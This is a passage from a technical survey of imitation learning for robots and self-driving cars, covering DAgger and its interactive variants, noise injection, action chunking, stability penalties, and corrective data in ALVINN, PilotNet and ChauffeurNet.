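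The proof does not guarantee that ε_N is small. It is small only if some available policy does well on all the collected states, including the strange ones that early policies reached. Gao and colleagues also caution that the bound does not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data. Neural networks also violate the convexity assumption, since their loss is not convex in the weights.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a task in which DAgger can settle permanently on the worse of two policies. The agent chooses left or right three times, but the learner can represent only "always left" and "always right". In three quarters of runs, the expert goes left each time. In the rest, chance puts it on the right-hand branch at the first step, and it then goes right twice. On average,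 "always left" disagrees with the expert on 0.5 steps per run, and "always right" on 1.

If most of the few initial demonstrations are of the unlucky kind, the learner starts with "always right". All its runs then follow the right-hand branch, where the expert's labels are left once and right twice. Most labels therefore favor "always right" in every round, and the policy never changes, whereas cloning enough expert runs would produce "always left". The guarantee still holds, but ε_N is one third, because even the best policy in hindsight gets a third of those states wrong. This start becomes exponentially less likely with more initial demonstrations. A policy that could choose differently at different steps would also avoid the problem.

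### Kart racing and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A human expert supplied the steering labels. The policy was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images.

More expert laps did not reduce the cloned policy's falls. The laps were nearly identical, so they showed almost nothing about how to return to the middle of the track. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between policies from different rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. These tests all used a single track, so they show that the policy learned to correct its errors there, but not that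 it could drive on other tracks.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner had only features of the recent images, its last few actions and Mario's condition, and chose which of four buttons to press. It was scored by average distance covered on randomly generated stages, each about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. Extra demonstrations didn't help, but DAgger's runs reached those positions, and the planner labeled them with the actions needed to get past the obstacle.

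In the Mario experiments, the policy reached an average distance of 2,980 when β dropped to 0 after the first round and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues tentatively attribute this small difference to more varied data. Without the expert's occasional actions, the early rounds filled with near-identical images of Mario stuck in one place. When β shrank by only 10% a round, learning was much slower and the policy was still improving when the experiment ended.

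### Why live labels are costly

The Mario planner could label any number of states with almost no effort. A human expert has to judge every state the policy reaches, often without controlling what happens next. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) faced this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they used DAgger to teach a small drone with one camera to fly between trees. Human pilots turn away from trees early, so their demonstrations contained no hard turns at close range. In later rounds, the policy flew the drone while a pilot moved a joystick that only recorded labels.

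Pilots labeling recordings could not see the drone respond to their commands, so they often steered too hard, and the policy could learn to do the same. They also reacted late when the drone suddenly turned towards a tree. The team added a line to the video showing roughly where the current command would lead, and let the pilots label at a third of normal speed. To prevent crashes, a pilot could take over or force a landing during flight, so the most dangerous states stayed out of the data. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if some learnable policy can stay within the safe region. After three rounds indoors, the pilot no longer needed to intervene. In forests, the system avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometers.

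Laskey and colleagues measured how hard labeling is in a study with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more to train one policy and labeled 40 learner runs to train another with DAgger. The policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the DAgger policy. Five of the students later watched their own demonstrations and tried to reproduce their commands with the labeling tool. The new commands correlated with the originals at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm.

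Bad labels are probably only part of the explanation, because the early policies also pushed the robot into positions that needed complicated corrections. With only two rounds of labeling, DAgger had little time to move past those positions. In simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert, the same researchers found that DAgger clearly helped a linear policy but had almost no advantage for a very flexible one. This agrees with the theory that cloning is enough when the policy class contains the expert and data is plentiful.

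### Takeovers and requests for help

A person who is in control can give more natural labels. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives until a human supervisor judges the situation unsafe. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and only the supervisor's actions during that stretch enter the training data. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. A DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure in about a kilometer, and a cloned policy had one collision and six departures over a similar distance. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little driving provides limited statistical evidence.

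The method also requires a supervisor who watches constantly and can react in time. To reduce this burden, other variants let the robot decide when to call for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), as Gao and colleagues describe it, has the robot call for help in unfamiliar states, where several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, and in risky states, where the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. But *DADAgger* (2023) reports that a biased set of models can agree on the wrong action, in which case the state goes unlabeled and the same failure can recur. This may explain why 30 of 50 rounds in one of its experiments ended in similar failures.

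*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model, rather than the policy's own confidence, to decide when the robot should call a person. The model estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot calls if progress drops sharply, as when an object slips, or stays flat for a while, as when the gripper keeps missing. After two rounds of corrections on four real-robot tasks, average success rose from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for another method. Each figure averages four sets of 20 runs, so small differences are weak evidence. The robot calls only after something has gone wrong, and it can keep missing grasps for several seconds before it calls.

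When the expert takes over affects what the policy learns. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six takeover times in a simulated drawer task. The policy could open the drawer but had trouble grasping an object in an unfamiliar pose. They trained copies of this policy on equal numbers of expert actions. Success was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. Immediate takeovers used many of the expert actions to open the drawer, which the policy could already do.

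Policies trained on takeovers that began after a failure did worse than policies trained on ordinary complete demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and model. These tests used a fixed rule in place of a human supervisor, who might step in earlier. They also measured success in unfamiliar set-ups rather than recovery from a given failure. A takeover just before a mistake shows the policy how to avoid it, while a takeover just after shows how to repair it. Choosing takeover times by overall success may therefore leave few recoveries in the data.

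*VR-DAgger* (2026) provides evidence that training on corrections to the policy's own states can also help in harder situations. In tasks with a pan, a drawer and a valve, policies trained with such corrections beat cloned ones by 6 to 14 percentage points when started from difficult states where they had received no supervision. Asking for help only when the policy was uncertain gave results close to those of full human oversight and took about 40% less time per recording.

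### When asking the expert pays

The finding that interaction cannot beat cloning in general, from Foster and colleagues, counts cost in whole runs. It compares a number of complete demonstrations with the same number of learner runs in which the expert labels every step. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labeled states instead. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for a single label, and updates the policy immediately. When it finishes, it picks one of the policies from its rounds at random for each new run. With m labeled states and probability at least 1−δ, the result falls short of the expert's reward by at most

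$$uT\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Here |Π| is again the number of policies training can choose from. Cloning could use the same m labels for m/T complete demonstrations, which would bound its shortfall at roughly RT log|Π|/m, where R is the largest total reward in a run. Stagger's bound is therefore smaller by a factor of about R/u. If each of 200 steps can earn 1 and the expert can recover from any mistake by losing 10 in reward, that factor is 20. Live labels would then be worth buying even at several times the price of recorded ones. But if only final success counts and one mistake can ruin the task, R and u are both 1, and the advantage disappears.

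On several of four simulated control tasks with T = 1,000, Stagger matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Both the theory and this comparison count labels but not the runs needed to collect them. Since Stagger uses one label per run, collecting 10,000 labels on a robot with a twenty-second task would take about 56 hours of running time, plus resets. The proof also assumes a deterministic expert whose policy the learner can represent.

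Interaction from scratch has another problem, which Li and Zhang illustrate with a drive along a cliff. One wrong action at the edge is fatal. Occasionally the car drifts onto a safe slope, from which the expert drives straight back. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and a policy that hasn't learned to leave stays there for the rest of the run. The expert never enters the rest area, so its demonstrations don't show the way out. Stagger can query the expert there, but its early policies keep driving off the cliff before they learn much about anything else.

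Warm-Stagger starts from demonstrations, considers only policies consistent with them, and then queries the expert as Stagger does. In the cliff task, the demonstrations teach it to stay on the edge, and a few queries can then teach it to leave the rest area. In a simulation of the task, cloning performed poorly even after its demonstrations covered about 80% of the slope states, because the rest area remained unlabeled. Warm-Stagger's general guarantee is not much worse than that of cloning or Stagger alone. The example is a good argument for combining the two sources to learn recovery, because demonstrations keep the agent alive long enough to reach the states where an expert's answer is most useful.

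### Learners too small to copy the expert

These guarantees assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that interaction has a different benefit when the learner can't. An expert's policy can include choices that don't affect the outcome, such as which of two equally good sides of a cup to grasp, and copying them all may take a large network. The expert's value function is often simpler. It gives the expected total reward for taking a given action in a given state and then letting the expert finish the task.

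Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a class of candidate value functions that contains the expert's. It learns the policy for one step of the task at a time:

1. It runs the policy learned so far to collect states at that step, and the expert labels them.
2. It finds the candidate value function that makes the expert's actions look most superior to the current policy's.
3. It shifts the policy towards the actions that this function rates highly, and repeats the last two operations many times.

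If the policy and the expert differ little under even the least favorable candidate value function, the policy must be nearly as good as the expert under the true one, which the learner doesn't know. The number of expert labels needed depends on the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. This result requires interaction with the expert. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with just two candidate value functions in which any method that learns only from recordings needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

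They tested a simplified version of OVI on four small control tasks. The expert network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers ranged from 64 units down to 2. Cloning and DAgger did well at full size but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI performed best across the sizes and still did well with 2 units. The worst-case number of labels grows with the fifth power of T, which would be prohibitive for long tasks, and the tasks tested are much simpler than those faced by a robot or a language model. But the experiments show that DAgger can collect labels in the right states and still fail because its policy is too small to reproduce those labels.

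### Rare faults and outdated labels

DAgger collects more labels for mistakes that the policy makes often, but it does not make outside faults any more frequent. The gripper motor in the earlier example fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs. If a team carries out 20 rounds of 100 runs each, the chance of seeing at least one motor failure is about 18%. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 runs, which would take 167 hours for a twenty-second task, and the team would probably still have labels from only a few failures.

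The DAgger guarantee can still hold despite such a rare failure, because it too concerns an average over runs, which the failure barely changes. Testing the policies from all the rounds would not help the developer choose one that handles the fault, because the test runs would almost certainly not include it. Letting the robot ask for help reduces the number of labels needed on ordinary states, but it can't make the fault occur.

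DAgger covers some outside faults by accident. If early policies often knock the cup over, the expert's labels also show what to do when somebody bumps the table and tips it. This works only if the fault leads to a state that the policy's own errors also produce. A weak motor changes how the arm responds to commands, and grasping errors made with a normal motor don't reproduce that change.

Labels from early rounds can also become less relevant as the policy improves, but DAgger gives every labeled state equal weight, however unlikely the current policy is to visit it. In the study with the ten students, many learner runs spent a long time in parts of the workspace that a trained policy would not need to enter. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot folding contest, describes a related misjudgment. Its author collected corrections mainly from the hardest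 starting positions, but the final round mostly used easier ones. The author suspects that more practice at clean folds would have scored higher. That lesson is reasonable for a contest, where the score depends on the typical case, but poor for a robot that has to survive an unusual failure.

As the policy improves, its remaining errors become rare too. If the cup policy's failure rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, a round of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. Deployment provides many more runs, and *Asking for Help* (2023) predicts that robots will meet many errors there for the first time. But it also notes that DAgger has to let the robot fail before the robot can learn to recover, and that operators would have to watch around the clock to collect corrections in deployment. Letting the robot fail may be acceptable when it drops a cup, but if a fault destroys the robot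 or injures someone, the first label would come after the harm was done.

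## Adding noise to demonstrations and committing to blocks of actions

A developer can also collect examples of small corrections without letting the learner control the robot. In noise injection, a program adds random disturbances to the expert's commands during a demonstration, so the robot repeatedly drifts slightly off course and the expert steers it back. In action chunking, the policy executes several predicted actions before it receives a new observation, and the demonstrations are unchanged. Either method can stop errors from growing exponentially in continuous control, but under different conditions.

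### Balancing a pole

Suppose a robot balances a pole, and x is the pole's tilt in degrees. Left alone, the tilt grows by 20% per step, and the robot's action a changes it directly:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+a_t$$

The expert chooses a = −0.7x, which halves the tilt at every step. But if every demonstration starts with the pole exactly upright, the tilt stays at zero and so does the expert's action. Any controller of the form a = kx then fits the data perfectly. If training leaves k at 0, an initial tilt of 0.01 degrees grows to more than 10 degrees in 38 steps.

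Suppose a program randomly adds 1 or −1 degree to each of the expert's actions as the robot executes it, while the dataset stores the intended action. If the first three disturbances are 1, −1 and 1, the tilt becomes 1, −0.5 and 0.75 degrees, and the expert's intended responses are −0.7, 0.35 and −0.525. A line through these points has a slope of −0.7, so the cloned controller also halves the tilt at every step.

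The slope doesn't need to be very accurate, since any k between −2.2 and −0.2 makes the tilt shrink. Real demonstrations contain natural tilt, but it may be too small to determine even a rough slope. If the natural tilt is typically 0.01 degrees and the recorded actions are typically off by 0.1, the slope estimated from 100 pairs has a standard error of 1. With the added noise, the typical tilt is about 1.15 degrees and the standard error falls below 0.01.

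If the dataset instead stored the executed actions, which include the disturbances, the disturbances would average out in this simple example. But the developer would need about 100 times as many pairs to estimate the slope equally well.

### Shaping the noise to the learner's errors

Control engineers had long added random inputs to a system when estimating a model of it. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, brought the idea to imitation learning and adjusted the noise to resemble the learner's own errors. Their method alternates between collecting data and updating the noise:

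1. The expert gives some demonstrations with the current level of noise.
2. Behavior cloning trains a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. A program compares the policy's actions with the expert's on demonstrated states and calculates the covariance of the differences, which captures their size and direction.
4. The developer scales this covariance to the total error expected from the final policy and uses the result as the noise for the next demonstrations.

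If the policy often misjudges sideways movements but rarely the height, the new noise mostly pushes the gripper sideways. The noise needs scaling because the policy will probably make larger errors in states it reaches itself than in states the expert reaches.

The method's theory bounds how much the policy's error can differ between its own runs and the noisy demonstrations. If each step's error is at most 1, the difference over a run of T steps is at most T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions of runs are. Without noise, D is infinite if the policy makes any error, because a deterministic expert would never take that action. Gaussian noise makes D finite, but the bound is only informative when D is below 2, because the total error can't exceed T anyway.

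Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained neural network as the expert. It performed as well as DAgger on all four. On Humanoid, which has 17 controls, it needed about a third of DAgger's computing time because it did not retrain the policy after every demonstration. During data collection, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned about 80% less than the expert. This difference matters on a real robot, which can fall during a bad run.

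In another experiment, four people taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 49% of tests. Adding noise with three times the measured error covariance raised this to 79%, but six times the covariance raised it only to 72%, perhaps because the stronger noise made the robot too hard to control. The theory assumes that the noise doesn't affect the expert's intended actions, which is easier to guarantee for a program than for a person.

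Some later methods don't need the expert to respond during the disturbance. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes work that perturbs recorded demonstrations and calculates the corrective actions afterwards. This saves the expert's time, but the corrections are only as good as the assumptions used to calculate them.

### Why committing to several actions can help

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain when chunking and noise work in terms of incremental stability. A system is incrementally stable if any two runs with states x and x′ and actions a and a′ satisfy

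$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\le K\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\|+K\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-j}\|a_j-a'_j\|$$

Here K is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. The effects of a different starting state and of each different action fade exponentially. With ρ = 0.9, a difference in action has about 35% of its original weight ten steps later. If the actions differ by at most d at every step, they can never make the states differ by more than Kd/(1−ρ), however long the task. Zhang and colleagues compare this property to recoverability, since both limit the lasting damage from one mistake.

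Many robot arms are roughly stable by themselves in this sense, because the policy outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and corrects small deviations. But a cloned policy's reactions can still make such a system unstable, as in the worst cases described earlier.

Chunking makes the policy respond less often. Suppose a policy plans each block of b actions by imagining how the state will change, and suppose its imagined runs are incrementally stable with the same K and ρ as the real system. Let L be the most that its action can change per unit of change in the state. Consider two real runs that differ by d at the start of a block. The imagined states converge, so the planned actions do too, and their difference at step j of the block is at most LKρ^(j−1)d. Putting this into the definition shows that, by the end of the block, the real states differ by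 at most

$$\big(K\rho^{\,b}+K^2L\,b\,\rho^{\,b-1}\big)\,d$$

With K = 2, L = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the factor in front of d is 5.6 for single actions, so the bound allows errors to grow. The factor first falls below 1 at b = 21 and is about 0.19 at b = 30. These are worst-case figures, and much shorter blocks may be enough in practice. The argument holds even if the imagined system doesn't match the real one, as long as both are stable.

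Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough blocks, the policy's total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, and that this constant does not grow with T. The required block length grows only with the logarithm of K and L. The guarantee holds only if the policy executes the blocks, so it does not cover a policy that predicts many actions but executes only the first before taking a new observation.

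They first tested this on an artificial system designed to make errors compound. Policies with blocks of 1 to 16 actions all fitted the demonstrations almost perfectly, with training errors of at most 10⁻⁶. Errors still grew exponentially when the policy observed the system at every step, and committing to blocks of actions reduced this growth. On a difficult simulated task of hanging a tool, executing slightly longer blocks sharply increased the success rate, but very long blocks lowered it again.

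### Memory as another explanation

Chunking may also help by making up for a policy's short memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that human demonstrators remember what they were doing, while many policies receive only the last one or two images. If a demonstrator pauses before grasping a cup, a policy that copies the pause may never move on, because those images don't show how long the pause has lasted. If the policy commits to a block of actions, it can finish the pause and start the grasp.

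Researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks, using either human demonstrations or a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. With human data, blocks of actions of intermediate length worked best. With the scripted expert, success was highest when the policy executed one action at a time. On one task, longer blocks became useful again when the researchers gave the script pauses and other behavior that depended on information hidden from the policy.

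Compounding errors still mattered when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the simple scripted expert on a furniture assembly task, executing four actions at a time worked best. The tool-hanging experiments used 50 or 100 demonstrations, which may partly explain why chunking worked better there even though the expert also relied only on the current state. That expert succeeded about 70% of the time, and Zeng and colleagues also suspect that keeping only its successful runs made its actions appear to depend on the past.

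A longer memory can replace some of the benefit of chunking. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 past frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy that saw two frames executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. The difference is small, but the policies with longer memory could also react sooner.

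The stability assumption may often fail on robots. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* compared how an injected action error changed when the robot finished its block of actions and when the policy chose a new action at every step. Choosing at every step rarely turned a growing error into a shrinking one. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, so the results don't show that robot tasks are generally unstable. But they suggest that neither chunking nor choosing at every step can dependably replace training on disturbed states.

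### Noise for systems that are not stable by themselves

In the pole example, if a gust of wind tilts the pole just after the policy observes it, the tilt grows by a factor of 4.3 during a block of eight actions, so chunking makes the problem worse. The 2^T worst case described earlier shows that changing the learning method can't solve the problem in general either, so the demonstrations have to change.

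Zhang and colleagues prove that simple noise can be enough to limit how far a learned policy deviates from the expert. In half the demonstrations, they add disturbances of a fixed size σ in random directions to the expert's actions, but they record the actions the expert intended. If the expert's control makes the system incrementally stable and the learned policy is smooth, the policy's total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times T/σ² times its error on this mixed data. Doubling σ reduces the bound by a factor of four, but σ can't exceed a limit set by how smooth the system and the expert are.

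Noise added to the demonstrator's actions pushes the state in the same directions as the policy's mistakes, because those also enter the system through actions, so the noise doesn't have to cover every possible state. Where deviations grow fastest, the noise also spreads the demonstrations most widely, which gives the policy the most information about how to correct those deviations. A developer can therefore collect all the data at once, without first running the policy to discover its errors.

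Some demonstrations should still be free of noise. Suppose action a in state x leads to state x + a, and the expert chooses −x, which brings the state to zero in one step. If the program adds 0.5 or −0.5 to every action, the noisy demonstrations contain states near 0.5 and −0.5 but none at zero. A policy that pushes the state away from zero only when the state is very close to zero would fit this data perfectly but fail in ordinary use, and a single run without noise would reveal the mistake.

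Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in 300-step runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and on Humanoid. They trained five policies for each setting and tested each policy 100 times. DAgger and DART used the same number of demonstrations as plain noise, split over five rounds.

| | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Noise sizes tested (σ) | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 |
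| Share of demonstrations without noise | 50% | 50% |
| Plain noise compared with DAgger and DART | About equal when the noise was large enough | More reliable, with better results than both |

On HalfCheetah, noise with σ = 1 changed each of the six controls by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even this much noise improved the policy when the dataset stored the intended actions, but performance collapsed when it stored the disturbed ones. Once there were enough noisy runs, the share of clean runs made little difference. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which has no low-level controller to keep it stable.

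The Humanoid result seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that noise of equal size in all directions worked poorly. They used a standard deviation of 1 for every control, while the largest noise in the newer experiment is only about 0.06 per control, so the size of their noise, rather than its shape, may explain the earlier failure. Five rounds may also be too few for DAgger, which did much worse on Humanoid in the DART experiments when it retrained only occasionally. The newer results show that plain noise can compete when data collection has to be simple, but not that it is generally better than learning from the policy's own states.

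Noise and chunking can also interfere with each other. In a long block, the expert's later actions respond to noise added after the block began. The policy can't predict that noise from the block's first state, so the later actions look partly random. Zhang and colleagues found that noise could help on the tool-hanging task, but warn that it can harm policies that predict long blocks.

### Training the policy to be stable

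A developer who knows how the robot moves can instead penalize unstable policies during training. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) adds such a penalty to the usual cloning loss. For each demonstrated state, a program calculates whether small deviations would grow or shrink under the current policy, using the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how the deviations change. In the pole example, the penalty would push k below −0.2 even if every demonstration had zero tilt, but calculating the penalty would require knowing the growth factor of 1.2.

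In an air hockey study, ten people each taught a robot arm for about two and a half minutes. Policies trained with the penalty on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data hit the puck more times in a row than ordinary cloned policies. With 20 minutes of combined data, the two methods performed about equally. In a simulated drone task, the penalty also gave higher success than DART with fewer demonstrations.

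Stability can conflict with the task, because a robot that stops moving may be stable. The method also discourages the policy from reacting strongly to an environment whose behavior is unknown. An air hockey robot has to react to the puck, so the developer must balance the penalty against the cloning loss.

### Dropped cups and failed tools

These methods mainly help with deviations that small adjustments can correct. Suppose a gripper misses a cup only if it is more than 10 millimeters off to the side when it closes, and noise shifts it sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2 millimeters. Then 10,000 demonstrations have only about a 0.6% chance of containing at least one miss. More noise would cause more misses, but it would also make the rest of the task harder to demonstrate.

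After a miss, the robot has to open its gripper, rise, find the cup and try again. Extra examples of small sideways corrections don't teach this procedure. The theory doesn't cover it either, because it assumes incremental stability, which requires two runs with the same actions to converge. A tiny difference in position can determine whether the gripper holds the cup, and a cup on the floor won't return to the gripper when the arm repeats the movements that would have carried it to the shelf.

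Like DAgger, adding noise to the expert's commands produces no data on most external faults, because the noise doesn't weaken a gripper motor or make a software tool return an error.

Chunking delays the response to such a fault. At ten actions a second, a policy that executes eight actions at a time may not respond to a slipped cup for 0.8 seconds. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) describes how later actions in a block rely on increasingly outdated information. In one experiment in *REACT* (2026), a robot that executed long blocks kept pouring rice past the target mark. Shorter blocks let the robot observe the scene more often but also gave it more chances to switch between incompatible ways of doing the task.

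## Perturbed and corrective data in driving policies

Adding noise to an expert's commands is risky on a public road because the car actually swerves. Much research on driving instead alters the recording after the human's drive, so that the car appears to be off course. A program then calculates the steering that would bring it back. This suits lane keeping, where the deviation is a small sideways shift and geometry gives a reasonable correction. Near-collisions with other cars are much harder to handle this way.

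### Shifted road images

The method goes back to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 5 hidden units, took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input, and learned while a person drove. Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, pointed out that a person who stays in the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

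ALVINN's training program shifted each image 7 times to the left and 7 times to the right in steps of 0.25 meters, so the van appeared to be up to 1.75 meters from its true position. It also adjusted the steering direction recorded from the driver to correct for each shift. The network could forget how to take curves during long straight stretches, so Pomerleau kept a set of 200 training images and replaced 15 of them in each cycle, choosing the ten with the lowest error and five at random. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, ALVINN could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

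A typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and the network could steer erratically when one appeared later. Shifting the recorded images couldn't add the missing cars. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) modeled what such rare scenes look like and added the modeled examples to the training data. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

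*End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) uses the term label augmentation for methods that change the image and the correct action together. Ordinary data augmentation changes only the image, for example by making it darker.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA applied the idea to a much larger network and about 72 hours of driving. They mounted three cameras behind the windshield, with the left and right cameras supplying real views from two off-center positions. Software generated views from other positions and from a car pointing in the wrong direction. It drew the size of each shift and rotation from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation measured in human driving. The new label for each view was a steering command that would return the car to the desired position and direction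 in two seconds.

The choice of two seconds determines how sharply the car turns back. Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second on a straight road, half a meter from the center of its lane. A simple return path curves towards the center for half of its length d and then curves back by the same amount, so the car ends up pointing straight ahead. For an offset y, the curvature must be 4y/d². In two seconds the car covers 40 meters, which gives a gentle turn with a radius of 800 meters. Returning in one second would require a radius of 200 meters. A recording of centered driving doesn't show which path a good driver would choose.

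The generated images also contain distortions. The software did not know how far away each object was, so Bojarski and colleagues assumed that everything below the horizon lay on flat ground and that everything above it was infinitely far away. If the camera is at height h and the car moves sideways by s, a point on flat ground that appears r pixels below the horizon should move by

$$\frac{s\,r}{h}$$

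pixels. With a camera 1.5 meters high and a shift of 0.75 meters, a point 75 pixels below the horizon moves 37.5 pixels. This is correct for lane markings. A tree trunk standing at that point should also move 37.5 pixels along its whole length, but the software moves the upper parts less and leaves anything above the horizon in place. The trunk therefore appears to lean.

Bojarski and colleagues found that these distortions, which grow with the size of the shift, did not greatly disturb training. A network could in principle learn to recognize an off-center position from leaning trees in the shifted images, but trees don't lean this way when the car really is off-center. Tests in their simulator would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because it generated its images in the same way.

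The road tests are better evidence. On a typical local drive, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. If each intervention takes six seconds, the value used in the simulator, that is about one intervention every five minutes. The network also drove 10 miles of highway without an intervention. But the study has no comparison with a network trained without shifted images, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project, describes the same basic method, in which software transforms the images from all the cameras to cover arbitrary shifts.

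### ChauffeurNet's edited trajectories

Waymo's ChauffeurNet avoids distorted camera images by using a drawing of the scene from above. A separate perception system detects the other road users, and a program draws them as boxes on a map. In Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), *ChauffeurNet*, the drawing covers 80 by 80 meters, with each pixel representing 20 centimeters, and extends 64 meters ahead of the car. It consists of several layers:

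- the lanes, curbs, crosswalks and stop signs
- the state of the traffic lights over the past second
- the speed limits and the planned route
- the car's current position and its positions over the past eight seconds
- other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over the past second

The network uses these layers to predict ten future positions of the car, 0.2 seconds apart, with a heading and speed for each. A conventional controller converts these predictions into steering, acceleration and braking. If a developer moves the car half a meter to the left, the program can redraw the scene from the car's new position without making trees appear to lean.

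The training data came from about 60 days of continuous expert driving, or 30 million examples according to the paper's abstract and 26 million according to its dataset description. Bansal and colleagues found that imitation alone was still not enough. For instance, on a narrow street with room to pass a parked vehicle, the model could get stuck behind the vehicle or hit it.

The model could also use the car's past positions to learn the shortcut described earlier, braking only if the car is already braking. To discourage this, Bansal and colleagues removed all past positions from half of the training examples.

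To create a recovery example, a program edits a recorded trajectory:

1. It keeps the start and end points fixed. It moves the midpoint, which represents the car's current position, by up to 0.5 meters along each axis and turns the car by up to 60 degrees. It chooses these amounts uniformly at random.
2. It fits a smooth curve through the start, the moved midpoint and the end. The first part becomes the car's past, and the second part becomes the path that the network should predict.
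3. It discards the example if the curve bends too sharply to be practical.

Each edited example has one tenth the weight of a real one, because the model might otherwise learn to drive erratically. In a training batch with equal numbers of both, the edited examples would supply about 9% of the total weight.

Some of the edited paths run through other vehicles or off the road. The developers kept these deliberately, since the real recordings contained no collisions, and added losses that penalize such behavior. At each future step k, the network estimates the probability B_k(x, y) that its car will cover each pixel. Let O_k(x, y) be 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere. For a drawing W pixels wide and H pixels high, the collision loss is

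$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

The off-road loss has the same form, but O_k marks the pixels outside the road. Another loss penalizes leaving the strip covered by the target path, regardless of speed.

The edited paths and the collision loss depend on each other. On ordinary recordings, the collision loss falls almost to zero once the network has learned roughly where the expert drove, because the expert never hit anything. The edited paths contain artificial collisions, so the loss remains useful throughout training. But it conflicts with imitation whenever an edited path runs through a parked car. To reduce this conflict, Bansal and colleagues used imitation dropout, which switches off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples.

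In closed-loop simulation, all five versions of the model handled simple lane following, stop signs and red lights well. The table gives their results on two harder tests with 20 scenarios each.

| Version | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane from an off-center start |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Collided about half the time and sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| With edited trajectories | Collided about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds, less reliably at higher ones |
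| With edited trajectories and added losses | Collided about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds, less reliably at higher ones |
| Same, with half the weight on imitation | Collided about half the time | Always recovered |
| Same, with imitation dropout instead | Collided in 10% of scenarios | Always recovered |

Training on edited trajectories alone taught the model to return to its lane at lower speeds but did not help it pass a parked car. Returning to a lane is a small correction, whereas passing a parked car requires leaving the lane deliberately. The off-center starting positions also resembled the edited training examples, so success from them is weak evidence that the model can recover from other kinds of error.

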